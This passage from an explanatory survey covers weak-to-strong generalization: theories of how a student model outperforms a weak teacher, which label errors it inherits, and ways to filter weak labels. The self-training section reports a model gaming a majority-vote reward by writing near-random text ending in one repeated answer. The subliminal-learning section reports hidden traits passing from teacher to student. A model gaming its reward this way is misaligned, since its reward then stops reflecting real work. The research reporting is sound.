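Charikar and colleagues tested the relation between gain and misfit on predictions of molecular properties, with a 12-layer student and two-layer teachers. They also tested it on language models that scored essays by English learners and rated French reviews of public services. In each case they trained only a final layer, and the student's gain over its teacher roughly followed the misfit. On the Lipop molecule dataset, the student's error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the teacher's error minus the misfit, so the exact inequality failed although the trend held.

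They also suggest using the theory to choose between students trained by different teachers, by picking the one with the lowest teacher's error minus misfit. This selected the best of eight students on two of the three molecular datasets. On the third, FreeSolv, the selected student had an error of 5.00, while the best had 3.84. Some of the calculated upper limits were negative, which is impossible for a squared error and confirms that the extra error terms were not negligible. The method also requires some clean labels to estimate the teacher's error.

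### Errors that contradict similar examples

A student may be able to reproduce the teacher's mistakes only by also getting similar examples wrong. Lang and colleagues base their theory on this idea and use it to explain two effects. In pseudo-label correction, the student gets examples right that the teacher labelled wrongly. In coverage expansion, the student does well on examples that the teacher did not label, for instance because the teacher's confidence was too low.

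In one example, a teacher labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by giving large weights to those two words and ignoring the rest, so it learns nothing beyond the rule. A student whose representation places paraphrases close together tends to give them the same label. The teacher mislabels a positive review that says "the horrible villain is superbly acted", but many paraphrases of that review don't contain "horrible", and some contain "incredible" and get the right label. This second student would have to contradict those correct labels to reproduce the teacher's mistake.

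The theory has two conditions. The student must be robust, which means that it gives most examples the same label as most of their neighbours, such as their paraphrases. The data must also expand. Consider only reviews that are truly positive, and let *U* be those to which the teacher gave the correct label and the student does too. Expansion with factor *c* requires that

$$P(\text{neighbours of }U\mid\text{wrongly labelled})>c\,P(U\mid\text{correctly labelled}).$$

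If the student gets 90% of the correctly labelled reviews right and *c* is 0.8, the neighbours of those reviews include more than 72% of the wrongly labelled ones. A fully robust student gives neighbours the same label, so it also gets those wrongly labelled reviews right. In practice, students are neither fully robust nor perfect on the correctly labelled examples, and the full theorem adds a penalty for each shortcoming.

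Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews from IMDb. The teacher was the two-word rule, and the student was a linear classifier on representations from SentenceBERT, a language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. The student's figures below are from the worst of five runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion factor *c* | 0.85 | 0.50 |
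| Teacher's error, where it gave a label | 11% | 33% |
| Student's error on the same reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Theoretical limit on that error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error where the teacher gave no label | 16% | 29% |
| Theoretical limit on that error | 37% | 33% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. This matches the theory, whose limit on the student's error is below the teacher's error only for negative reviews. On reviews without a weak label, the student did much better than guessing for both classes. This helps explain why self-training can discard low-confidence labels and still produce a classifier that works on the discarded examples.

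The measurements of expansion are only estimates. The researchers generated neighbours with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4, then trained classifiers on different samples to look for the set of reviews that expanded least. Checking every possible set would take far too much computation, so a set that expands even less may exist. The experiment also used a much cruder teacher than a language model.

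### Hard patterns next to easy ones

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) ask which training examples let the student outperform the teacher. They assume that an example can contain an easy pattern, which both models can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. They call examples with both patterns overlap points, and their share of the data the overlap density.

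The teacher in the shop example mislabelled "Arrived in two days and broke in three". If the customer had written "Terrible. Arrived in two days and broke in three", the word "terrible" would probably have led the teacher to the correct label. The student is trained on that label together with the whole review, including the contrast between fast delivery and early failure. With enough such reviews, it can learn to recognise the contrast and correctly label reviews that don't contain an obviously negative word.

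Reviews with only the hard pattern contribute little, since the teacher's labels for them are highly unreliable. Shin and colleagues conclude that the amount of data for learning the hard pattern depends on the number of overlap points, not the size of the whole dataset. If 5,000 of the shop's 100,000 reviews were overlap points, the student would in effect have 5,000 examples to learn it from. In a simulation, a student with very few overlap points performed poorly and sometimes did worse even on easy patterns. As the share of overlap points increased, its accuracy rose steeply, then approached that of a strong model trained on clean labels.

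Overlap points are difficult to find because both models label them well, just as they do examples with only an easy pattern. Shin and colleagues identify them in two steps:

1. They separate out the examples on which the teacher has low confidence, and treat these as containing only the hard pattern. An algorithm that looks for an abrupt change in the confidence scores sets the threshold.
2. They compare the representation of each remaining example with those of the hard examples, using the absolute value of the inner product, which is large when two representations point along the same line. The examples most similar to a hard one count as overlap points.

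The first step will misclassify examples that the teacher labels confidently but wrongly, as our small model may do with sarcasm. It will also misclassify examples that the teacher is unsure about because they contain no useful pattern.

The same procedure can help a developer decide where to collect data. Shin and colleagues sample each available source once and estimate its overlap density. They then repeatedly draw from the source with the highest score, which is its estimated density plus a bonus for having few samples so far. The bonus makes it less likely that an unlucky early sample will rule out a good source. They report that student performance tracked overlap density, both when fine-tuning pretrained models and when combining several weak sources of labels. They also report that choosing sources this way made better use of pseudo-labelled data on various datasets. Their theorem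 builds on Lang and colleagues' theorem, with overlap points acting as the correctly labelled neighbours of hard examples.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that a small neural network that learns its own features by gradient descent can learn hard signals from overlap, meaning images that contain both easy and hard signals. Each artificial image has three patches, two with signals and one with noise. The hard signals can have either a positive or a negative sign, so the teacher, a linear network, can only guess on images with only hard signals. The student has a nonlinear layer that can respond to both signs, so it can learn the hard signals if enough images also contain an easy one.

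Oh and colleagues found that the student learned the right patterns before it learned the teacher's mistakes. With abundant data, it reached almost zero error on the true labels while still disagreeing with some of the teacher's labels. When they continued training until it fitted all the teacher's labels, its error on the true labels rose to near the teacher's level.

### Stopping before the student copies the mistakes

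Several researchers have calculated the effect of early stopping in random-feature networks. These networks have two layers. The first has random weights, and training adjusts only the second. Strength is measured by width, the number of neurons in the random layer. Such networks are simple enough to describe with exact formulas but still share some behaviour with deep networks.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, follow a design by Medvedev and colleagues (2025). The teacher is a narrow network with the best possible output weights, so all of its error comes from its limited width. The student is infinitely wide, starts with all its output weights at zero and trains on the teacher's predictions. We can break its output down into components that it learns at different speeds. After training for a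 time *t*, it has copied a fraction

$$1-e^{-\psi_i t}$$

of component *i* of the teacher's output, where a large *ψᵢ* means fast learning.

Suppose the teacher again has weights (1.2, 0.6), but the student can represent both features. If *ψ* is 1 for complaints and 0.01 for length, at time 5 the student's first weight has reached 99% of the teacher's and its second has reached 5%. Its weights are about (1.19, 0.03) and its error is 0.038, less than a tenth of the teacher's 0.40. By time 500 the second weight has also reached 99% of the teacher's, and the student's error is back to about 0.40. Early stopping can therefore filter out teacher errors even when the student could represent them, provided that the student learns the truth faster than those errors.

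The improvement has a limit, which Medvedev and colleagues proved and Oliveira and Paquette derive by another method. Suppose that the true function is a single component of size 1, and that a teacher with too few neurons captures on average only 1 − *ε* of it. Oliveira and Paquette's formulas then divide the teacher's error into two parts:

$$\varepsilon=\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon).$$

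The teacher's error *ε* is the sum of *ε*², which comes from the part of the true function missing from its labels, and *ε*(1 − *ε*), which comes from errors specific to its random neurons. A student that stops training at the right time can remove most of the second part, but it can't recover what is missing from the labels. When both errors are measured relative to the size of the true function, the student's can be no smaller than the square of the teacher's, so if the teacher's error is 0.1, the student's is at least 0.01.

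Oliveira and Paquette show that a student can match this limit up to a constant factor, which is a quadratic improvement. Their main result covers data spread evenly over a sphere and a true function made of one spherical harmonic, a regular wave pattern on the sphere's surface. The teacher must also be wide enough to learn something about that pattern. When the true function combines several patterns, the best time to stop training for one may be wrong for another, and the improvement can be smaller. The result also relies on the unproven assumption that the network's features behave like Gaussian random variables, although simulations closely match the formulas.

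Language models have not shown improvements on this scale. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, the average error fell from 20.8% for the teachers to 17.5% for the students, whereas squaring the teachers' error would give about 4.3%. The comparison is loose because the experiments measured the share of wrong answers, while the theory uses squared error. The theory does explain why Burns and colleagues saw accuracy peak and then decline during training.

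### When the improvement grows with more data

The teacher in those calculations had unlimited clean data. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give both models finite samples and replace early stopping with ridge regularization, a penalty on large weights. They ask whether the student only lowers the error by a constant factor or improves the scaling law, the rate at which error falls as the amount of data grows. The difference becomes large with enough data. Halving the error takes 16 times as many examples if error is proportional to *n*^−0.25, but only four times as many if it is proportional to *n*^−0.5.

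Wu and colleagues find that the answer depends on how well the developer has tuned the teacher:

- If the teacher's tuning is optimal, the student cannot improve the scaling law.
- If the tuning is not optimal and most of the teacher's error is variance, meaning that it comes from the particular sample and noise in the training data, a student with the right regularization and size can always improve it.
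- If most of the error is bias, meaning that the teacher is too constrained to fit the true function, the student can improve the scaling law in some settings.

In some cases the student's error falls with more data at the best rate that any method could guarantee, even though the teacher's error does not fall to zero. Ildiz and colleagues (2025) had earlier found no improvement in the scaling law for linear regression without regularization.

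These results suggest that some weak-to-strong gains come from correcting a poorly tuned teacher, and that regularizing the teacher better would have achieved part of those gains directly. The quadratic improvement is consistent with this, because that teacher's output weights are optimal for its width, but its width is too small.

### Too many weak labels

In the calculation for random errors, more labels always helped. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that more labels can hurt when they come from a fixed teacher. Its teacher and student are linear models of the same size, and both train until they fit their data exactly, with no early stopping or regularization. The student can still outperform the teacher if the number of weak labels, *m*, is neither too small nor too large.

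The weights (1.2, 0.6) illustrate this too. Suppose the student is first trained on one example that involves only complaints. Many weights would fit its label, and the training method selects the smallest, (1.2, 0), which has an error of 0.04. A second example, involving only length, sets the other weight to 0.6, which makes the student an exact copy of its teacher, with an error of 0.40. If the example about length had come first, the student's weights would have been (0, 0.6) and its error 1.36, far worse than the teacher's. A small sample helps only if it tends to reveal the true pattern before the teacher's errors.

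In Zeinalpour and Najafi's model, whether the student outperforms the teacher depends on how unevenly the inputs vary in different directions and on how much noise the teacher has fitted. They calculate the values of *m* for which the student does better. These can be all values below the number of parameters, a single interval or two separate intervals.

The student then has more random features than the teacher. The scarcer resource, either labels or student features, is called the active bottleneck, and it determines how much of the teacher's error the student filters out. When labels are the bottleneck, adding too many labels removes the student's advantage. When student features are the bottleneck, more labels help because they only reduce estimation noise.

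There is some evidence of the same effect in language models. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, a large study of distillation by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found that too many teacher-labelled examples made the student overfit to its teacher and pushed the weak-to-strong gain towards zero, even when the student was much larger than the teacher. Labelling another million reviews may therefore not improve the shop's large model.

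### Fitting every label without harm

A student can also fit every wrong label and still do well on new examples, which is called benign overfitting. It occurs when a model has so many features that it can fit the errors in its training labels by making tiny adjustments across many unimportant features. These adjustments mostly cancel out on new inputs.

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove an extreme case. Their teacher trains on *n* clean labels, and as *n* grows its accuracy approaches 50%, the same as guessing. The student trains on a much larger number of labels from the teacher and could represent the teacher perfectly. Its accuracy still approaches 100% if the number of teacher labels grows fast enough with *n*, but approaches 50% if that number grows slowly. In some settings, the same strong model would fail if trained on the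 *n* clean labels instead.

The teacher's labels must still contain at least a slight signal. If errors are random, for example, a weak label with 51% accuracy carries 0.02², or 0.0004, of a clean label's information, so it would take 2,500 weak labels to replace one clean label. The errors of Wu and Sahai's teacher are not random, but having many labels can make up for a weak signal in a similar way.

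Wu and Sahai's result depends heavily on the student's features. Both models are linear classifiers with Gaussian features, and the true label depends on a single direction, which stands out much more clearly in the student's features than in the teacher's. Wu and Sahai interpret this as an idealised form of better pretraining. Oh and colleagues also found benign overfitting in their small nonlinear networks, but only with enough data. With less data, memorising noise harmed the student.

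### Recognising a familiar task

Pretraining may explain more of the student's advantage than anything that happens during training on the weak labels. A large language model can probably already distinguish satisfied customers from dissatisfied ones, formal reviews from informal ones, and thousands of other categories, so the labels only have to indicate which distinction the shop wants. Charikar and colleagues consider it plausible that GPT-4 produced the original OpenAI result this way, by inferring the task from the weak labels and then applying its own greater ability.

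Unreliable labels are enough to identify the correct distinction among those a student has already learned. With 200 labels of 70% accuracy, the correct distinction would agree with about 140 labels and an unrelated one with about 100. Even the best match among 1,000 unrelated distinctions would usually agree with fewer than 130. The student would therefore need only a few hundred weak labels, far fewer than if it were learning a new skill. But training would select the wrong distinction if the teacher's mistakes followed another one the student had learned. For example, if the teacher labelled reviews by whether delivery was prompt, "prompt delivery" would fit the labels better than "satisfied".

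Results from earlier sections support the elicitation explanation. Llama 2 70B did much better at school mathematics with a few of a weak model's solutions in its prompt than after fine-tuning on all of them. Students with little or no pretraining barely outperformed their teachers, if at all.

These findings show that pretraining matters, but they don't separate elicitation from the other mechanisms, because pretraining also gives the student the kinds of representation that the other theories rely on. In Charikar and colleagues' theory, the representation makes the correct answer easy to express but not the teacher's mistakes. In Lang and colleagues' theory, it places paraphrases close together. Elicitation explains where the student's ability comes from, while the other theories explain why training on wrong labels does not destroy it.

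### Which explanations apply to language models?

The table compares the models covered by the proofs with the evidence from language models.

| Explanation | Proved for | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the student cannot represent | Students whose functions form a convex set, with extensions | Charikar and colleagues trained a final layer on fixed representations |
| Errors that contradict similar examples | Robust classifiers on data that expand | Lang and colleagues trained a linear classifier, with a two-word rule as teacher |
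| Overlap of easy and hard patterns | Data with separate easy and hard features; small nonlinear networks | Shin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models |
| Early stopping | Random-feature networks | Burns and colleagues saw accuracy peak and then fall |
| A limited number of weak labels | Linear and random-feature regression | Busbridge and colleagues saw the gain disappear with too many labels |
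| Benign overfitting | Linear classifiers; small nonlinear networks | None from the proofs' own settings |
| Elicitation | No comparable theorem | Prompting experiments and tests of pretraining checkpoints |

The improved scaling laws and the quadratic improvement have also been shown only for random-feature models. The closest tests of a theorem, by Charikar and colleagues and by Lang and colleagues, kept the language model's representation fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the representation, so a student may gradually become able to express errors it could not express at the start. A developer who fine-tunes the whole model therefore has less protection than these theorems suggest, which makes it more important to monitor accuracy on clean labels during training.

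## Which label errors does the student inherit?

Suppose the shop's small model ignores the word "not", so it mislabels every review that contains a negation, such as "not bad" or "would not buy again", and labels the rest correctly. If negated reviews make up 10% of the total, its labels are 90% accurate. Now suppose another small model is also 90% accurate, but its mistakes are random flips. The large model would learn very different things from these two sets of labels, even though they are equally accurate.

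### Random flips and repeated mistakes

By the calculation in the previous section, a label with a 10% chance of a random flip carries (1 − 2 × 0.1)², or 0.64, of the information in a clean one. The shop's 100,000 labels would therefore be about as informative as 64,000 clean labels. Random flips mostly increase the amount of data the student needs.

The model that misreads negation has a flip rate of 0 on ordinary reviews and 1 on negated ones. For the negated reviews, the factor 1 − 2*r* is −1. Its square is 1, so each of these labels is as informative as a clean label, but about the wrong answer. Among 100,000 reviews, 10,000 consistently train the large model to read "not bad" as dissatisfied, and a million reviews would contain 100,000 such examples. The large model's accuracy therefore levels off at 90%, and more labels from the same teacher cannot raise it.

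Many real errors fall between these extremes. For example, the small model might mislabel only some negated reviews, in no pattern that the large model can detect.

| Share of negated reviews misread | Teacher's error | Student's error with unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4% | 0% |
| 60% | 6% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

If the teacher mislabels 40% of negated reviews, a student that learns the more common answer gets them all right. If the teacher mislabels 60%, the more common answer is wrong, and the student does worse than its teacher on these reviews. The labels have to be mostly right within each group of inputs that the student can tell apart, not just overall.

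The floor applies to a student that can represent the teacher's mistake and trains long enough to learn it. A suitable representation or early stopping may let the student do better, but neither benefit comes from having more labels. The shop can't detect the floor by testing on weak labels, because a student that has copied its teacher perfectly will agree with all of them. Testing on the 1,000 staff-labelled reviews would reveal the problem, since about 100 contain a negation.

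### Why tolerance of random noise does not carry over

Neural networks can learn even when most of their training labels are wrong, if the errors are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits to the training data for every correctly labelled one. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 in every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 if all had been random. Their best network still classified 91% of the test images correctly. With ten random labels per clean one, a network reached 85% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With five per clean one, a network's top five guesses included the right category for 70% of ImageNet photographs.

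This tolerance requires a lot of data. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean labels when they added ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when they added fifty. The total number of labels therefore rose 23-fold, from 22,000 to 510,000, while the correct label's lead over each wrong one shrank by a factor of 4.6, from 1/11 to 1/51. That is close to the increase that the rule for random flips predicts, which is 4.6 squared, or about 21-fold.

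*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) considers noise that is equally likely to produce any of the wrong labels. It proves that certain networks, given unlimited data, reach the best possible accuracy as long as the share of wrong labels is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, where *K* is the number of categories. For ten categories the limit is 90%, the point at which the labels are random guesses.

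Rolnick and colleagues also tested noise in which the wrong labels favored the categories that a network most easily confuses. This made little difference until one wrong label became almost as common as the right one. But in all their experiments, the noise depended at most on the category, not on the individual image. A 4 might be labeled "9" more often than "2", but every 4 had the same chance of being labeled "9". They suggest that the random labels in each training batch pull the network in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the correct ones add up.

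A model's errors don't satisfy this condition. A weak classifier mislabels the 4s that look like 9s, and it makes the same mistake every time. For those images, the wrong label is the most common one, so its effects add up instead of cancelling out. We therefore can't infer much from the experiments about how a student will cope with a teacher's mistakes, even when a much smaller share of the labels is wrong.

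### A teacher's value depends on its student

Two teachers with equally large systematic errors can produce students with different errors. In the previous section's rating example, the student could respond to the seriousness of a complaint but not to the length of the review. The true weights for these two features were (1, 0), and the teacher's were (1.2, 0.6). A second teacher with weights (1.6, 0.2) would have the same squared error as the first, 0.40. The student copies only the first weight, so its squared error is 0.04 after training on the first teacher's labels and 0.36 after training on the second's.

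Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, develop this point into a theory. They argue that a teacher's worth depends on its errors after they have passed through the student's learning rule. For a student that finds the best fit among the functions it can represent, we can split the teacher's error *e* into a part the student can represent, *e*<sub>in</sub>, and a part it cannot, *e*<sub>out</sub>. If *A* is the error that the student would make even after training on clean labels, then

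$$\text{teacher's error}=\|e_{\text{in}}\|^2+\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2,\qquad \text{student's error}=A+\|e_{\text{in}}\|^2.$$

The student inherits *e*<sub>in</sub> in full and filters out *e*<sub>out</sub>. This restates the relation between gain and misfit. The formula describes a student with unlimited data, so additional labels cannot reduce the student's error below ‖*e*<sub>in</sub>‖².

In one of Li and Cai's examples, two sets of teachers each have an average squared error of 5, but the student's expected squared error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The sets differ only in whether the teachers' largest error lies in a direction that the student can represent. In a simulation with many teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions, but only 0.34 when the errors had more structure.

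Li and Cai prove that, in general, running candidate teachers on unlabelled reviews can't identify the better one, because a disagreement between two teachers doesn't show which is right. They construct two possible sets of true answers, both compatible with the same predictions from two teachers. Under one, the first teacher's squared error is 3.25 and its student's is 1 higher. Under the other, the teacher's error is 11.25 and its student's is 3 lower. Even with unlimited unlabelled data and as many trained students as they liked, a developer couldn't tell which case applied. Any method that uses only this information to predict whether the student will improve on its teacher must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. The developer needs some clean labels, or reliable knowledge of how the teachers were trained, to decide which case applies.

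These results assume squared error and a linear learner, such as a final layer trained on a fixed representation. Li and Cai use only synthetic data in their experiments and leave open how often accuracy and value diverge in practice. The clear division between errors the student inherits and those it filters out may not hold for a fully fine-tuned language model.

### Teachers and students that make the same mistakes

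Goel and colleagues provide evidence from language models that a teacher's value depends on the student. They measured how similar the two models' mistakes were before training, using a score that corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{agreement expected by chance}}{1-\text{agreement expected by chance}}.$$

Suppose a teacher answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a student 75%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 60% of the questions and both wrong on 5%, so they would agree on 65%. If they actually agree on 79%, *κ* is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.4. Goel and colleagues' full measure, CAPA, also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

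Across 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues found that students gained more from training when their errors were less similar to the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. Much of this reflected the accuracy gap between teacher and student, and controlling for that gap weakened the correlation to −0.35. Similarity therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in gains that the accuracy gap doesn't explain. Goel and colleagues note that they have not shown that similarity causes smaller gains, because that would require making a model less similar without also making it less capable.

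They also measured how often students repeated their teachers' mistakes. On test questions that the teacher got wrong but a strong model trained on clean labels (the ceiling model) got right, the weak-to-strong student was right 71.9% of the time, so it repeated a little over a quarter of these mistakes. On questions that the teacher got right but the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, so it had learned some correct answers from the teacher that the ceiling model missed. A student that answered correctly whenever either the teacher or the ceiling model did would have scored 89.2%, compared with 86.3% for the ceiling model alone.

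Similarity also affects labels that are scores. Qwen2.5-72B, marking written answers without an answer key, judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, though the two models scored 41% and 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions. All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. If such a judge supplied training scores, it could reward a student for the mistakes they share.

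This problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues studied 130 language models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. However, they compared each model with others of about the same accuracy, so the trend doesn't directly show that the mistakes of a weak teacher and a much stronger student are becoming more alike.

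### Inherited miscalibration

A student can also inherit its teacher's level of confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, if it gives many reviews a 70% chance of being "satisfied", about 70% of them are. The small model that misreads negation might be almost certain of every answer but right only 90% of the time. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, would be about 0.10. A student that copied its probabilities exactly would be just as overconfident.

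Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a limit on how far the two models' calibration can differ. For questions with two possible answers, their result becomes

$$\left|\text{student's calibration error}-\text{teacher's calibration error}\right|\le\sqrt{1-e^{-d}},$$

where *d* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities. If *d* is 0.1, the calibration errors can differ by up to 0.31. At 0.01 they can differ by up to 0.10, and at 0.001 by 0.03. The student is therefore free to be much better or worse calibrated than its teacher until it imitates the teacher very closely.

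Yao and colleagues measured calibration in GPT-2 and Pythia models that learned to recognise the less harmful of two responses. Larger students tended to have larger calibration errors. With larger teachers, the students became more accurate, but their calibration errors first fell and then rose. Yao and colleagues suggest that this reflects a trade-off between the teacher's own calibration and how closely the student matches it. A more accurate teacher may therefore produce a more accurate student with less trustworthy confidence scores. The models were small, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

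### When the labels come from a changing model

The teachers so far were fixed, so their mistakes stayed the same throughout training. In self-training, the model that supplies the labels can change as it learns from them. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested an extreme version with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 mathematics problems. The researchers treated the most common final answer to each problem as correct and rewarded the solutions that reached it. The updated model then generated the answers for the next step.

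This worked well at first. On three sets of training problems, the model's best test accuracy was about twice its starting accuracy. With two of the sets, it roughly matched a model trained on the correct answers. On DAPO, the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model began writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Its reward jumped at the same time because all 32 solutions now agreed.

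When a model labels its own training data, it can be rewarded for agreeing with its most common answer. Early in training, that answer is often right, so the reward favors correct solutions. But the easiest way to agree is to give the same answer to every problem, and once the model learns to do this, its labels no longer depend much on the problems. A fixed teacher that mislabels the 10% of reviews with negation still labels the other 90% correctly, but when a model labels its own data, its errors can spread.

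Shafayat and colleagues avoided the collapse by having the original model label all the problems once, then training the new model on these stored answers. Training was much more stable, and the model performed about as well as the version trained on constantly updated labels. Some of the stored answers were wrong, but they could not get worse as training continued. Training on only the easiest third of DAPO also delayed the collapse. All of these experiments used one model, so it's uncertain how quickly others would collapse.

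Ordinary weak-to-strong training avoids this problem because its teacher is fixed. The risk returns when a method also uses the student's own current predictions as labels. The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues does this, but its balanced threshold stops the student from satisfying the confidence term by giving every review the same label.

### Can labels pass on unrelated traits?

The student may even learn something from its teacher that has nothing to do with the task. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported this effect and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

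1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. They discard any response that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it sometimes names cats far more often than before.

The numbers don't mention cats, so nobody could remove the preference by searching for the word. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that the original work found no such transfer between models that started from different random parameters. Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect transfer between models that start from the same parameters, which is that training the student to match any of the teacher's outputs moves its parameters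 in a direction aligned with the teacher's.

That would make the effect largely irrelevant to weak-to-strong training, where teacher and student usually have different sizes and can't start from the same parameters. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer between different models. They fine-tuned many students on number sequences and compared how strongly each one preferred the teacher's animal with how strongly students trained on a neutral teacher's sequences did. The last column includes only the students with a stronger preference than every neutral-teacher student, so it overstates the typical effect.

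| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded every neutral comparison | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo models | 14% | 2.5 points |

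The effect can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is much weaker. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often appeared only after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

The results were different when Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text and trained them on soft labels, which were the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Teachers passed preferences to students in 26 of 30 pairs with different base models, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion, which is the direction that matters when a small teacher labels data for a large student. It acquired little from the larger models when they taught it.

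But the soft labels were partly related to the trait, because they included the teacher's probabilities for animal names. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the training signal sharply reduced the effect, and almost none of it remained when the 160-million-parameter model taught one with 410 million. A soft label for "satisfied" or "dissatisfied" includes probabilities for only those two answers.

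Studies also differ on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. The transfer was strongest at an intermediate number of added parameters and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, a student named wolves in 50.4% of its responses when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none. The untrained model named them in 8.9%. Tang and colleagues did observe transfer when they fine-tuned a whole model, so LoRA isn't essential. Their model was much smaller than the 7-billion-parameter one that Nief and colleagues mainly used, which may explain the conflicting results.

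Most of this evidence concerns preferences for animals, and none of these experiments used yes-or-no labels. The shop's hard labels can carry far less hidden information than long sequences of numbers can, and its two models have different sizes, so any transfer would probably be weak. Developers who train on a small model's worked solutions or rewritten web pages have more reason to check for transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the teacher's responses cover a broad range of subjects.

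## How can weak labels be filtered, corrected and combined?

More labels from the same teacher cannot remove its systematic errors. A developer can instead discard labels that are probably wrong, combine several labellers, replace doubtful labels with better ones, or train the student with a different loss. All of these methods need some information about which labels are wrong, and they differ mainly in where they get it.

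### Filtering by confidence

The teacher's confidence is the easiest source of this information to get. Suppose a teacher labels 100,000 reviews with 80% accuracy, and the shop keeps only the half the teacher is most confident about. Under the earlier rule for random errors, the full set is as useful as 0.36 × 100,000, or 36,000, clean labels. The value of the confident half depends on how well confidence separates right labels from wrong ones.

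| Accuracy of the confident half | Accuracy of the other half | Value of the confident half in clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 65% | 40,500 |
| 90% | 70% | 32,000 |
| 85% | 75% | 24,500 |

Discarding half of the labels helps only in the first row, because in this example the confident half has to be more than about 92% accurate. A filter that catches systematic errors can help more than this, because it also reduces the lowest error the student can reach. But if the teacher confidently misreads "not bad", a confidence filter will keep all of those mistakes.

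In tests on multiple-choice questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that selecting labels by the teacher's confidence worked barely better than selecting them at random. The student OLMo2-13B scored 75.1% when trained on the most confident labels and 74.7% when trained on random ones, while Qwen3-14B scored 85.7% with the most confident labels and 86.0% with random ones. Confidence was more useful when the researchers measured it with five worked examples in the teacher's prompt, which raised the scores to 77.9% for OLMo2-13B and 86.5% for Qwen3-14B.

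### Trust functions

A teacher's internal activity may reveal more about its mistakes than its stated probabilities do. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, the hidden state, for every token. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use hidden states to predict which labels are right:

1. The teacher answers questions from a source dataset with clean labels, and the researchers mark each answer right or wrong.
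2. They take the hidden state from the teacher's last layer at the final token of each answer. They then train a small network, the trust function, to predict from this state whether the answer is right.
3. The teacher labels a target dataset without clean labels, and the trust function gives each label a score between 0 and 1.
4. The researchers keep the labels with the highest scores and fine-tune the student on them.

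The trust function needs little extra computation, because the teacher already produces the hidden states while labelling. The tests of general knowledge used MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, as the source and five other sets of multiple-choice questions as the targets. The table shows average accuracy on the targets. All three training methods used the same number of examples.

| | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
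|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student without training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Trained on random weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Trained on labels chosen by the trust function | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Trained on clean labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

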